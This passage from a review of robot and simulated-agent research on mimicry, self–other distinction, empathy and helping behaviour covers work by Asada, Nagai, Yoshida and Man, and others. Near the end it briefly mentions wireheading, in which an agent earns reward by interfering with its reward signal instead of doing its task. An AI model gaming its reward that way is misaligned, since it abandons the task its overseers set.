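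MEI is weaker evidence for Heyes's theory than she suggests. Its designers gave it a mechanism for synchronising with a person's voice and movements. They loosely modelled this mechanism on mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. So MEI copied people from the start, and learned only which physical state went with which style of voice. This is closer to a compromise between the two theories, in which babies are born able to mimic and learn what the mimicry means. Asada, who co-designed Watanabe's robot, also leans towards this view, describing the human system for motor resonance as fairly hardwired or at least working very early in life.

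### How much did the robots learn for themselves?

The designers and the caregivers contributed a great deal to all three systems:

| | Designers supplied | Person supplied | Robot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Axes of pleasure and arousal, robot's expressions, stored information for sorting faces | A copy of each expression | Which human expression goes with which state |
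| Ogino and colleagues | The same axes, four expressions, the rules for relatedness and stress | Copied expressions, then a scripted interaction | 25 pairs of faces and states, and how the red object usually moves |
| Lim and Okuno | Two physical states, four features of voice and movement, synchronisation | A tone of voice to suit each state | Which tones go with which state |

The caregiver did the hardest part of the matching. To copy the robot's smile, a person has to recognise it as a smile and know how to produce one, which the robot cannot yet do. If the person had frowned whenever the robot smiled, the robot would have learned by the same rule to respond to frowns with pleasure. Heyes thinks babies also get the matching from their caregivers, so this is not really a flaw in a model of her theory. But the robots had unusually good teachers, whereas a parent copies a baby about once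 a minute and is sometimes distracted, late or in a different mood. Experiments could make the caregiver gradually less reliable to find out how much mirroring the learning rule needs. Heyes points out that the children of depressed mothers receive less mirroring and are less empathic, but those families may differ in other ways, including genetically.

A more serious limitation is that the designers gave Watanabe's robot distinct internal states, each with its own expression. Some psychologists believe that mirroring helps infants learn to tell their own emotional states apart, so that a baby with a vague unpleasant feeling gradually learns to distinguish anger from sadness. The robot cannot test this idea because it started with the kind of distinctions that infants are thought to learn. Asada assumes that infants are born with only the two axes of pleasure and arousal, and asks how happiness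 and anger develop from them. To answer that with a robot, designers would have to avoid predefining both its emotional states and its expressions.

Some robots have learned their facial expressions. In *Learning to Make Facial Expressions*, Wu, Butko and colleagues (2009) let a robotic head with 31 degrees of freedom try out movements while expression-recognition software analysed video of it and gave feedback. The head learned to make realistic expressions in less than an hour, but it was learning to match categories of human expression already built into the software.

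In more recent work, the person has to learn as well. *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (2023) builds on a set-up by Lemhaouri and colleagues in which a humanoid robot babbles roughly like an eight-month-old to express an internal need. The designers still choose the needs, but the caregiver no longer knows in advance what the robot's sounds mean, and has to offer it one object after another until something satisfies it.

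## Can a robot learn to tell itself from others, and does affect help?

After training, the internal state of Watanabe's robot shifts towards pleasure when it sees a smile, but the robot keeps no record of whether the pleasure started with itself or with the person smiling. To treat the pleasure as someone else's, it would need a self–other distinction, the ability to tell its own body, actions or feelings from those of another. Asada proposed stages through which a robot might acquire this ability.

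### Asada's three selves and seven steps

Asada's stages partly follow the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of the self, and they have no sharp boundaries between them. All depend on synchronisation, in which the infant adjusts the timing of its movements to something outside itself.

An infant first interacts with objects, by banging, knocking and reaching for them, and learns to predict what happens. When the infant's rhythm synchronizes with the object's, the phase difference between them is zero, as when two drummers strike together. Asada calls the self at this stage the *ecological self*. The infant does not yet represent other people explicitly, even if a caregiver is playing with it.

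Next, the infant synchronises with a caregiver. It initially takes the caregiver's actions for its own, partly because its senses and movements are too immature to separate the two. The caregiver gradually helps less, and they start taking turns, for example by passing a ball back and forth. The phase difference is now 180 degrees, because one waits while the other acts, so the infant has to learn when to hold back. During this period it comes to represent the caregiver as someone else and acquires an *interpersonal self*.

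Later, the child learns to swap roles, and to stop interacting with one partner and start with another. It can also direct its actions at imaginary objects, such as food or a phone. Asada takes this kind of play as a sign of a *social self*.

He expects simple synchronisation to give rise to the ability to hold back, and later to the ability to switch partners, without engineers adding either. He gives no equations for how this would happen, so it is a hypothesis that still has to be implemented.

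Asada matches this development to a sequence of seven steps in emotional life:

| Step | Self and other | Emotional response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not distinguished | Emotional contagion |
| 2–4 | Increasingly distinct, but in matching emotional states | From contagion to affective and cognitive empathy |
| 5 | Distinct, in different emotional states | Sympathy and compassion |
| 6 | The self observes itself as if it were someone else | Enjoying sad music |
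| 7 | Self and other each extend to a group | Envy and schadenfreude |

Emotional contagion does not require distinguishing oneself from others. For example, in one experiment, a mouse watched another mouse receive electric shocks while a tone played, and later froze at the tone although it had never been shocked itself. Affective empathy (being moved into a state like another's) and cognitive empathy (knowing another's state without necessarily sharing it) both require the distinction. Sympathy also requires people to regulate their own emotions, so that they can recognise a friend's distress without becoming equally distressed.

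The last two steps are more speculative. In the sixth, someone who enjoys sad music recognises the sadness while feeling pleasure, which Asada interprets as a division between an observed self and an observing one. In the seventh, members of a group share emotions with each other but not with a rival group, so they may take pleasure in the rivals' misfortune (schadenfreude).

Asada mostly treats the self–other distinction as something that makes richer emotions possible, and gives less attention to the possibility that emotion helps a child draw the distinction in the first place. His sequence also looks more linear than some of his own evidence suggests. He cites a brain-lesion study by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues in which damage to one frontal region impaired cognitive empathy and damage to another impaired affective empathy. If the two kinds of empathy are separable, a robot might acquire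 either without the other.

In 2015, Asada had no computational model of the whole sequence to report, only models of parts of it, such as Watanabe's robot. He cited a 2010 system by Takahashi and colleagues as a model of taking another's perspective. Its robot recognised what someone was doing from how far each movement advanced a shared goal, without needing the movement's exact path. Asada used a robot with deliberately poor eyesight as his example of the beginnings of the self–other distinction.

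### How blurred vision links self and other

*Emergence of mirror neuron system* (Nagai, Kawai and Asada, 2011) proposes that infants' poor vision helps mirror neurons develop. On a widely accepted account, these neurons result from learning to associate movements with the sight of them. Nagai and colleagues objected that the existing model of this process could not tell self from others because its sensory input was too simplified. In their account, a young baby sees only a blur, so its own waving arm and its mother's look alike, and it connects both with the motor command for waving. As its vision sharpens, it begins to see the two arms as different, but both remain connected to the command.

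In the 2011 model, the designers set in advance how quickly the robot's vision would improve. Kawai, Nagai and Asada (2012), in *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning*, let the pace depend on the robot's learning. Their infant-like robot, M3-Neony, sat facing an experimenter. Each waved the right arm, the left arm or both, either vertically or horizontally, choosing among these six gestures at random. The experimenter moved two to three seconds after the robot. The robot's head was fixed, so it saw the experimenter's whole upper body but only the arms of its own body.

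Software converted the video into arrows showing how each part of the image was moving, and then blurred the arrows by direction, position and time. The amount of blur depended on a "maturational clock", $\psi$, which rose from 0 to 1:

$f(z, z', Z) = \exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{2}\left(\dfrac{z - z'}{Z - (Z-1)\psi}\right)^2\right)$

Here $f$ is how much a movement at $z$ counts as a movement at $z'$, and $Z$ is the initial width of the blur. For direction, $Z$ is 180 degrees, so at the start, when the robot registers rightward motion, a movement to the left counts 61% as much as a movement to the right. Halfway through development this falls to 14%. By the end, a difference of only 30 degrees reduces the weight to practically zero. Blurring in time also hides the experimenter's delay.

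The robot learned as follows:

1. It grouped similar blurred movements into clusters.
2. It strengthened the connection between the cluster it was seeing and the motor command it was executing, using a form of Hebbian learning.
3. When the number of clusters had stayed the same for a set number of learning steps, its vision sharpened slightly.
4. When sharper vision split a cluster, the new clusters inherited the old one's connections.

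Because clusters pass on their connections when they split, the robot could learn from someone who was not copying it. Suppose an early cluster contains both the robot's own vertical wave and the experimenter's. The robot sees its own wave whenever it gives the command for that movement, so the cluster becomes strongly connected to the command. When the cluster splits, the new cluster for the experimenter's wave inherits that connection. Watanabe's robot, by contrast, needed a caregiver who copied its expressions. The blurred-vision method does require a robot to see its own movement, however, so it works easily for an arm but would need a mirror for a face.

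Kawai and colleagues trained each version of the robot on 120 prerecorded samples and averaged the results over 20 trials. A robot with sharp vision from the start connected its motor commands to its own movements but not to the experimenter's. Robots whose vision improved during training learned both connections, which were clearest when vision improved slowly at first and quickly later. The robot produced that pattern itself if it waited at least five steps before each improvement, but a fixed timetable with a similar curve also worked well. After training, seeing the experimenter wave both arms vertically and then horizontally activated the robot's matching motor commands.

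This gives the robot a basis for imitation and a limited kind of self–other distinction. Its own gestures and the experimenter's fall into different clusters because they look different and one comes later, but the robot has no label marking either cluster as its own. It also has no pleasure or distress. Asada therefore calls this the development of imitation and not of empathy. He still places the model in his sequence, from the first step to somewhere between the second and third, because he thinks imitation and empathy are closely linked.

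Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, later explained the distinction by how well a baby can predict what it senses. The baby's brain receives a copy of each motor command and predicts the sensation that will follow. The prediction error is the difference between the two:

$e(t+1) = s(t+1) - \hat{s}(t+1)$

where $s$ is the actual sensation and $\hat{s}$ the predicted one. With practice, the baby's own body produces almost no error. Other people continue to produce a moderate amount, and a toy is predictable while the baby is holding it but less so otherwise. By this criterion, a tool in use might count as part of the body. Nagai accepts this, and cites evidence that monkeys' brains represent tools in that way.

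*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes how many organisms, including relatively simple ones, use copies of their motor commands to cancel sensations they cause themselves, which makes outside events stand out. This process does not require any state to be good or bad for the organism.

### A humanoid that finds its own body

More recent work has largely solved a much harder version of the bodily part of the problem, again without affect. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, gave a Unitree G1 humanoid a camera view containing two bodies and had it work out which was its own. The robot had no labels or description of its body, but it did have proprioception, the sense of body position, in the form of 29 joint angles and the direction it was facing.

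A separate program first outlines the two bodies, and the system adjusts the silhouettes to a standard position and size. One neural network then encodes the robot's joint angles and another encodes each silhouette, so that the system can compute how similar they are. It weights the two silhouettes by these similarities:

$\alpha_k = \dfrac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau}}$

where $s_k$ is the similarity of silhouette $k$ to the joint angles, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the choice more decisive. The system combines the silhouettes using these weights. In training, it learns to match each set of joint angles to the combined silhouette from the same moment, and to reject those from 31 other moments. The other body moves independently of the robot's joints, so giving it weight makes the right moment harder to pick out. The system gradually learns to favour the robot's own silhouette,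 although nobody ever tells it which one that is.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 25,667 real images of the robot with a person, and separately on 9,000 simulated images of two identical robots. They compared it with a version that weighted both silhouettes equally and with general-purpose models that process images and text. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
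|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Equal weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

The result with identical robots is more informative because the system can identify itself only by matching posture to joint angles. When the other body is human, a system can succeed just by choosing the robot-shaped silhouette, which may be how LLaVA reached 77%.

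Accuracy depended heavily on $\tau$. If one silhouette's similarity is 0.01 higher than the other's, a $\tau$ of 0.003 gives it 97% of the weight, while a $\tau$ of 0.3 gives it only 51%. In the experiment with a person, accuracy fell from 99.69% to 68.84% between these two settings. It also fell to 89.74% when Chen and colleagues stopped standardising the silhouettes' size, and to 87.65% when each moment competed with only one other. Accuracy varied erratically with the number of values in each encoding: 75.38% with 8, 99.69% with 16, 93.40% with 32 and 98.60% with 64. The method therefore works very well with the right settings, but it might not work as well on another robot without fresh tuning.

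The robot then used the silhouettes it had chosen to learn a three-dimensional model of its body. To test how much this depended on telling self from other, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with the other body's. They measured how closely the predicted silhouette overlapped the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.902 with the robot's own choices, the same as with perfect labels. It fell to 0.867 with 90% correct labels, 0.716 with 70% and 0.107 with 50%. With moderately corrupted labels, a faint extra body appeared around the other figure. The model learned from the robot's own choices guided its hand to a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

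The camera stood about two metres in front of the robot, so the robot saw itself from outside, as an infant normally does only in a mirror. The experiment with identical robots also paired images at random, so the second robot never reacted to the first. A partner that copied the robot would be much harder to distinguish from the robot itself, because the system compares postures at a single moment and cannot use a delay to detect the copy. Caregivers often copy babies, so this is an important gap if the system is meant to model infancy.

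### A robot that guesses what it is

A robot might also work out what kind of thing it is. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, connected a wheeled robot's sensors to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that also processes images. The model received camera images, distances to nearby obstacles, and data on position and motion. It repeatedly estimated what it was, how big it was, how it moved and what its surroundings were like, using these inputs and a summary of its earlier answers. The prompt avoided technical terms such as "sensors" and required an answer even when the model was unsure.

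The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit" and later as a mobile indoor robot that navigated autonomously. On a scale from 0 to 5, its answers averaged 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings. The size score is generous, since the model estimated the robot's length at 24 centimetres when it was actually 54. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the answers, using written criteria, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report no comparison with human judges.

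They then removed one source of information at a time. Without the camera, the average identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often identified itself as a hovering inspection drone. Without its earlier answers, its new answers became incoherent, with scores jumping between 0 and 5. Removing any one of the other sensors made little difference.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues relate these results to the psychologist Philippe Rochat's five levels of self-awareness. They credit the robot with the first two levels (telling itself from the environment and locating itself within it) and partly with the third (identifying itself). Crediting it with the first seems too generous, because for Rochat that level involves separating events one causes from events one does not. A standard navigation program drove the robot, so the language model never chose a movement and had no intended result to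 compare with what happened. The model also did not have to pick out its own body from others.

The experiment tests whether a model with extensive prior knowledge of robots can infer from sensor data that it is attached to one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from infancy. In their statistical analysis, the model's identification of itself affected its understanding of its movement more than the reverse, and they attribute this to the knowledge it had acquired before it received data from a robot.

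### What counts as evidence of a minimal self

*An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) reviews ways to test for a "minimal self", meaning awareness of oneself as the immediate subject of an experience, without memories or a life story. The minimal self has two main parts, ownership (the sense that this body is mine) and agency (the sense that I caused this action).

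Some measures compare how people respond to sensations they cause and sensations they don't. Newborns turn towards a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when someone else touches them as when their own hand does. Adults find a touch less ticklish if they produce it themselves. In one experiment, people used one hand to control a robot that stroked the other, and the stroking felt more ticklish when the experimenters delayed the robot's movements.

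Lang, Schillaci and Hafner trained a humanoid robot to predict how its arm movements would look, and its prediction errors were larger when a person moved in front of it. Another robot learned the usual delay between sending a motor command and seeing the resulting movement, and used that delay to identify parts of its own body. Georgie and colleagues criticised this method for relying on timing alone, without combining vision with the sense of body position.

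Another test, the rubber hand illusion, concerns ownership. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible dummy hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the dummy is theirs. They also tend to judge their real hand to be closer to the dummy than it is. Hinz and colleagues produced this shift in a robot arm. In 2019, Georgie and colleagues believed this was the only such experiment on a robot. But studies in people have found no correlation between the size of the shift and how strongly a person feels the illusion, so a robot that shows the shift may not have reproduced the sense of ownership.

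A third measure, intentional binding, relies on people perceiving a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than an involuntary movement and the same effect. It may measure agency less directly than researchers had hoped, because some studies suggest that controlling when something happens is enough to produce this shift in perceived time.

Psychologists usually check such measures against what people report feeling. Georgie and colleagues point out that a robot's reports cannot serve this purpose. The language model's fluent self-descriptions do not change this, because it could have produced similar sentences about someone else's sensor data. These tests can therefore show whether a robot distinguishes its body or actions from another's, but not whether it has an experience of doing so.

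By that standard, Chen and colleagues have good evidence for a working counterpart of ownership. Their robot finds its own body even beside an identical one, and it combines vision with body position, as Georgie and colleagues had asked. They have not shown agency. If someone lifted the robot's arm, the joint angles would change along with the silhouette, and the robot would still correctly identify its body. But it could not tell that somebody else had moved it, because the system does not use motor commands. Experimenters could test for agency by moving the arm on some trials, letting the robot move it on others, and checking whether the robot can tell the difference.

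### How could an experiment show that affect helps?

A robot can therefore learn to tell its body from other bodies without affect. Affect might still help infants do so, and some evidence comes from gentle touch. Slow stroking activates nerve fibres that respond to pleasant touch and send signals to the insula.

Della Longa, Filippetti and colleagues (2020), in *Synchrony of Caresses*, tested 50 five-month-olds. Each baby saw two videos of another baby being stroked on the forehead, while an experimenter stroked the watching baby's forehead in time with one of them. The experimenter used a hand for half the babies and a brush for the others, and stroked either slowly (3 cm per second) or fast (18 cm per second). Babies preferred the synchronous video only when stroked slowly with the brush, looking at it for 55.48% of their viewing time. The figure was 49.86% with fast brushing and just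 under 49% with the hand at either speed.

Della Longa and colleagues conclude that pleasant touch may help infants notice synchrony between what they see and what they feel, but the evidence is weak. They had expected skin contact to work best, but a caress from a real hand had no effect. They also treated each trial as independent in their statistical test, although every baby contributed about seven, which can make a small difference look more reliable than it is.

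*Self or (M)other?* points out that neither video in such tasks shows the baby itself, so a preference reveals that the baby is sensitive to an overlap between its own body and someone else's. *Body Perception in Newborns* reports that newborns already detect this kind of synchrony, so some of the ability is present almost from birth, whatever pleasant touch adds by five months.

A robot experiment could test whether affect helps beyond the extra information that touch provides. It would work best where matching joint angles to vision often fails, such as when a partner copies the robot's posture. Experimenters could compare three versions of the robot: one with only joint angles and vision, one that also senses touch, and one in which the same touch also lowers arousal. If the second did as well as the third, touch would have helped only by providing another signal to match. If the third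 learned faster or made fewer mistakes, the good or bad value of the touch would have contributed.

Affect is more likely to help a robot tell feelings apart than to help it tell itself from others. In *Artificial Pain*, Asada proposes that a sense of pain is a key component in shaping a robot's conscious mind, through the development of empathy, morality and ethics, but he credits the mirror neuron system with promoting a concept of self and others. *Cognitive Development Based on Sensorimotor Predictive Learning*, a summary of research by Nagai and others, describes a model by Horii and colleagues that developed typical categories of emotion only when its sense of touch was sharper than its other senses and could distinguish pleasant from unpleasant from the start. This suggests that affective touch can help an agent distinguish happiness from anger, but not that it helps the agent distinguish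 its own anger from someone else's.

Suppose a robot's arousal rises both when one of its motors overheats and when it sees a distressed partner. Either event might raise arousal to 0.6, but the robot should rest the motor in the first case and attend to the partner in the second. It cannot decide which to do from its arousal level alone, even if it can also find its own silhouette. It would have to learn to tell whether the distress came from its own body or its partner's.

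The robot should start with a single arousal value, its temperature readings and its view of the partner, because storing "own distress" and "caught distress" as separate variables would build in the distinction it is meant to learn. Robots in all groups should be equally good at finding their own bodies. In one group, a caregiver would cool the robot's motor when the distress was its own and comfort the partner when the distress was caught from the partner. A second group would receive the same responses at times copied from the first group's sessions, so these robots would get as much care but could learn nothing from its timing. A third group would receive no care.

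The experimenters would then heat a motor while the partner looked calm, show a distressed partner while the motors were cool, and do both at once. If the first group responded correctly more often than the other two, that would be evidence that responsive care had taught the robots to tell their own distress from their partner's. The experimenters could also repeat the training with an equally informative signal that had no effect on arousal. If those robots did just as well, the benefit would have come from the information in the care rather than its calming effect.

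## Does sharing another's distress lead an agent to help?

A robot that could tell its partner's distress from its own would still need a reason to help. Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University and Kingson Man, who had earlier published with Damasio, used simulations to study what might provide that reason. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), they gave pairs of simulated agents a need for food and examined when one would feed the other.

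### Reward as a fall in drive

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and comes to prefer those that lead to reward. Usually a designer decides what earns reward, such as a point for each object put away. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2011, reward depends on the agent's own body. The agent has internal variables, such as energy, and each has a set point. Its drive, $D$, measures how far the variables are from their set points, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

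$r_{t+1} = \beta (D_t - D_{t+1})$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. In one of Yoshida and Man's settings, the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, $\beta$ is 100, and a piece of food adds 0.1. A hungry agent that eats its way from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers its drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and earns a reward of 9. Going from −0.1 to 0 earns only 1, and going from 0 to 0.1 costs 1, so the agent has a reason to stop eating when it is full.

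It might seem that such an agent would do well to starve itself so that it could enjoy a bigger meal later. But getting hungry costs exactly as much reward as the meal gives back, and the agent values later rewards less than earlier ones. If $\gamma$ (less than 1) is the factor by which it discounts each further step, the sum of all its future rewards is

$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1} = \beta \left[ D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t \right]$

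The agent therefore gets the most reward by keeping its drive low at every future step. Unlike Hiolle's Nao, which had built-in responses to arousal, these agents have to learn what to do.

### When a fed agent shares its food

Yoshida and Man started from the primatologist Frans de Waal's report that brown capuchin monkeys will share food through a mesh when only one of them has any. They simulated three settings:

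- **Food sharing.** A "possessor" has food and either eats it or passes it to a "partner", which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and stays low until the agent gets food. The simulation restarts if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.
- **Grid.** The partner is trapped at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other end. To help, the possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and pass it on. Energy now varies continuously.
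- **Field.** Both agents move freely in two dimensions. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to feed it. Accidents occasionally reduce a healthy agent to this state.

They compared four kinds of agent. One had no empathy. One had cognitive empathy, meaning that it observed its partner's energy but its drive depended only on its own. One had affective empathy, so its partner's drive counted towards its own even though it could not observe the partner's energy:

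$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5 \times D_{\text{partner}}$

An agent with full empathy had both the observation and the coupled drive.

In the food-sharing setting, simple arithmetic largely predicts the result. The drive is $-\ln 0.95$ (about 0.05) when energy is high and $-\ln 0.05$ (about 3.00) when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. Suppose the possessor is fed and its partner is hungry. The possessor is sure to stay fed if it eats, but passing the food carries a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. Passing also ends the partner's hunger, which lowers the coupled drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 when the partner's drive has a weight of 0.5. More generally, passing gives a lower expected coupled drive than eating whenever that weight exceeds 0.1.

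The same count covers the other cases:

| Possessor | Partner | Drive avoided by eating | Drive avoided by passing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0.29 | 1.47 | Pass |
| Fed | Fed | 0.29 | 0.15 | Eat |
| Hungry | Hungry | 2.94 | 1.47 | Eat |
| Hungry | Fed | 2.94 | 0.15 | Eat |

This calculation covers only one step, so the threshold for a trained agent may not be exactly 0.1. If the partner's drive has no weight, every number in the passing column becomes zero and eating is always better, even if the agent observes the partner's hunger.

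The simulated agents behaved accordingly. In 20 runs per condition, agents with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely passed food, and the runs ended early. Agents with affective or full empathy kept themselves and their partners fed. Agents with only affective empathy could not see when their partners were hungry, so they passed food often and somewhat indiscriminately. On the one-step count, a fed agent in that position should pass about every third step. Agents with full empathy were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

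The pattern was the same in the grid and the field, where the agents had to discover the sequence of actions needed to help. In one recorded episode in the field, an agent with affective empathy collected food and took it to a partner that could no longer move, which let the partner move again.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the contrast with a much smaller program that plans ahead using fixed rules instead of learning. Information about the partner's energy made no difference unless the partner's shortfall also entered the agent's own regulation. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched this coupling off or gave it a false reading of the partner's energy.

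Sanyal's agent switched from eating to passing food only at a weight of about 0.91. It started with little more than half its maximum energy, so it was giving up a meal it could use, whereas the fed agent in the worked case gives up only some protection against a small risk. In a longer task, which required carrying food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the agent to help when staying alive took little energy. When Sanyal raised the energy required and changed how much energy food provided, no weight up to 1 led the agent to rescue its partner, so caring about a partner does not guarantee that an agent will help.

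### Reading a partner's hunger

So far the simulation had given agents their partners' true energy levels. Yoshida and Man next made them infer these from an outward expression:

1. A fixed neural network turns each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers, which the other agent can observe. Both agents have the same network.
2. The possessor trains a second network, the decoder, to work back from its own expression to its own energy, which it already knows.
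3. It applies the decoder to its partner's expression and gets an estimate of the partner's energy.
4. It uses the estimate to calculate the partner's drive.

Unlike Watanabe's robot, this agent doesn't need a caregiver to show it which face goes with which feeling, because it can observe its own expression.

The table gives the number of steps both agents survived in the grid, averaged over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Agents with cognitive or full empathy observed either the partner's raw expression or the decoded estimate.

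| Empathy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent in the grid loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when its energy reaches −1. A partner that started at the set point and never ate would last 333 steps, so the agents with cognitive empathy were in effect letting their partners starve.

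Training the decoder clearly improved the results for full empathy. The benefit is less certain for affective empathy, where the intervals with and without training overlap. The intervals for trained affective and trained full empathy also overlap, so it is unclear whether observing the partner further improved survival in this setting.

Yoshida and Man had not expected untrained decoders to produce helping, and in the food-sharing setting they did not. They suggest that the grid's continuous energy levels may explain the helping seen there. This could work because a random network's output still changes gradually as the partner gets hungrier. If the output moves away from zero, the estimated drive rises with real hunger and falls when the partner is fed, even though the estimate is wrong. With other random weights, the output would move toward zero instead. That would explain why the results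 varied so much, but nobody has tested it.

### What the designers built in

The coupled drive looks like a shared feeling, but it is worth writing out the reward it produces:

$r_{t+1} = \beta (D_{\text{own},t} - D_{\text{own},t+1}) + 0.5 \beta (D_{\text{partner},t} - D_{\text{partner},t+1})$

The equation gives the agent its own reward plus half of the reward its partner would get. A designer could arrive at the same equation by giving the agent a bonus whenever its partner eats. When the partner goes hungry, the agent's score falls but its energy does not.

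Concern for the partner is therefore an assumption of the model, and the agents learned how to act on it. Yoshida and Man (2024) acknowledge this in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis.

Sanyal argues that the coupling in the 2026 model is not a relabelled bonus, because the partner's distress enters the agent's regulation before the program scores any action. But one term in that score is the coupled distress, with a weight of −0.4. The program therefore subtracts 0.4 times the coupling weight from the score for each unit of the partner's shortfall, in addition to the less direct effects. Sanyal is more careful about the negative result, noting that without coupling the partner's state could not affect the score. The experiment therefore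 cannot show that observation never leads to helping in richer systems.

Self-interest could lead an agent to help if its partner could return the favour. This is impossible in the food-sharing and grid settings, but in the field any agent might have an accident and need rescuing. Uncoupled agents still did not help there, but this is weak evidence against self-interest because an agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man list for food sharing, a rescue that far ahead has almost no value. A more far-sighted agent might find it worthwhile to keep its potential rescuer alive.

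The model also assumes the self–other distinction. The agent receives its own energy and its partner's through separate inputs, and the drive has a separate term for each, so the agent never has to work out whose hunger it is sensing. The results therefore don't show how a robot with a single arousal value could tell its own distress from its partner's.

Decoding works because both agents have the same expression network. If a partner's expression when hungry resembled the agent's own expression when full, the decoder would wrongly classify the partner as full. A robot reading a human face has a similar problem, since its body and expressions differ from a person's. Yoshida and Man could measure how much this matters by making the two networks less and less alike.

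The agents in the simulations also could not escape their partners' distress. The partner's state entered an agent's drive wherever the agent was and whatever it did, so the agent could reduce that part of the drive only by feeding the partner. If the coupled drive had depended on what the agent saw, the agent might have shared the distress fully but learned to look away, as infants do in the still-face experiment, instead of helping. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) discusses a general version of this problem called wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward by interfering with the signal instead of doing the task.

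### Helping to correct a prediction

Jimmy Baraglia, working with Nagai and Asada at Osaka, had already built robots that help without any shared distress. Infants begin helping at around 14 months, for example by handing an adult an object that is out of reach. Many psychologists attribute this to an early form of empathy. In *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior*, Baraglia and his colleagues doubted that empathy fully explained it, because 18-month-olds also help animated spheres with no human features to reach their goals. Some autistic children who have difficulty connecting emotionally with others are almost as good as other children at helping when something is out of reach.

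In a 2014 account, an infant that sees someone reach for a toy predicts that the person will grasp it. If the person fails to grasp it, the infant can correct its prediction error by grasping the toy itself. This looks like help to an onlooker, but the infant does not intend to help, because it does not yet distinguish other people's goals from its own.

The robot in Baraglia (2016), in *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, learns from its own actions how often one movement follows another and how long each usually takes. When a person starts a familiar action, the robot predicts the most likely next movement, which has probability $P$. If the current movement normally takes $T$ seconds and $t$ seconds have passed, the prediction error is zero until $t$ exceeds $T$. After that it is

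$PE = P \times (1 - e^{-(t - T)})$

The robot carries out the predicted movement itself once the error exceeds 60% of $P$, which happens about 0.9 seconds after the movement is overdue.

Baraglia tested this on an iCub that had learned to push a toy car and to cover a marker. Over ten trials with five people who reached for the objects without completing the actions, the robot completed the action 80% of the time for the car and every time for the marker. It acted about five seconds after recognising the reach. In one failure, the robot performed the action it had predicted even though the participant had withdrawn his hand and begun something else.

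These tasks suited the robot because pushing a car or covering a marker has the same result whoever does it. If a person reaches for a mug, the robot predicts a grasp, then grasps the mug and keeps it, which removes the prediction error but leaves the person without a mug. The same problem appeared in an earlier simulation with a wider range of actions. With the most training, the program acted in 54.76% of the cases in which someone failed to finish an action, but it helped in only 19.04%. When it acted without helping, it had usually predicted the person's next movement correctly, but making that movement was no use to the person.

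When someone reaches for an object, infants usually hand it over. In *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (2015), Baraglia, Nagai and Asada proposed that a robot should predict the outcome of an action instead of the movement. If it expects the hand and the mug to come together, it can bring the mug to the hand. This would improve the robot's helping but not its understanding of people, because it would treat a person as one more object in the scene. The paper describes only expected results, and Nagai still listed perspective-taking as an unsolved problem in 2019.

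Baraglia's robot would do nothing for a starving partner that sat still, because it would have no unfinished action to complete. Yoshida and Man's agent would leave the toy car where it was, because moving it would not feed anyone. Each model explains a kind of helping that the other does not, so an infant picking up a dropped clothespin for someone is, by itself, poor evidence that the infant shares the person's distress. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing how infants respond to a person who fails at a task calmly and to one who is visibly upset but not attempting anything.

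In practice, waiting for a prediction error before helping may not be the best policy. Baraglia also had 18 people do tabletop tasks with a robot. The robot performed best when it helped whenever it could, and people preferred choosing when it should help over having it step in after they got stuck.

### Does artificial empathy require vulnerability?

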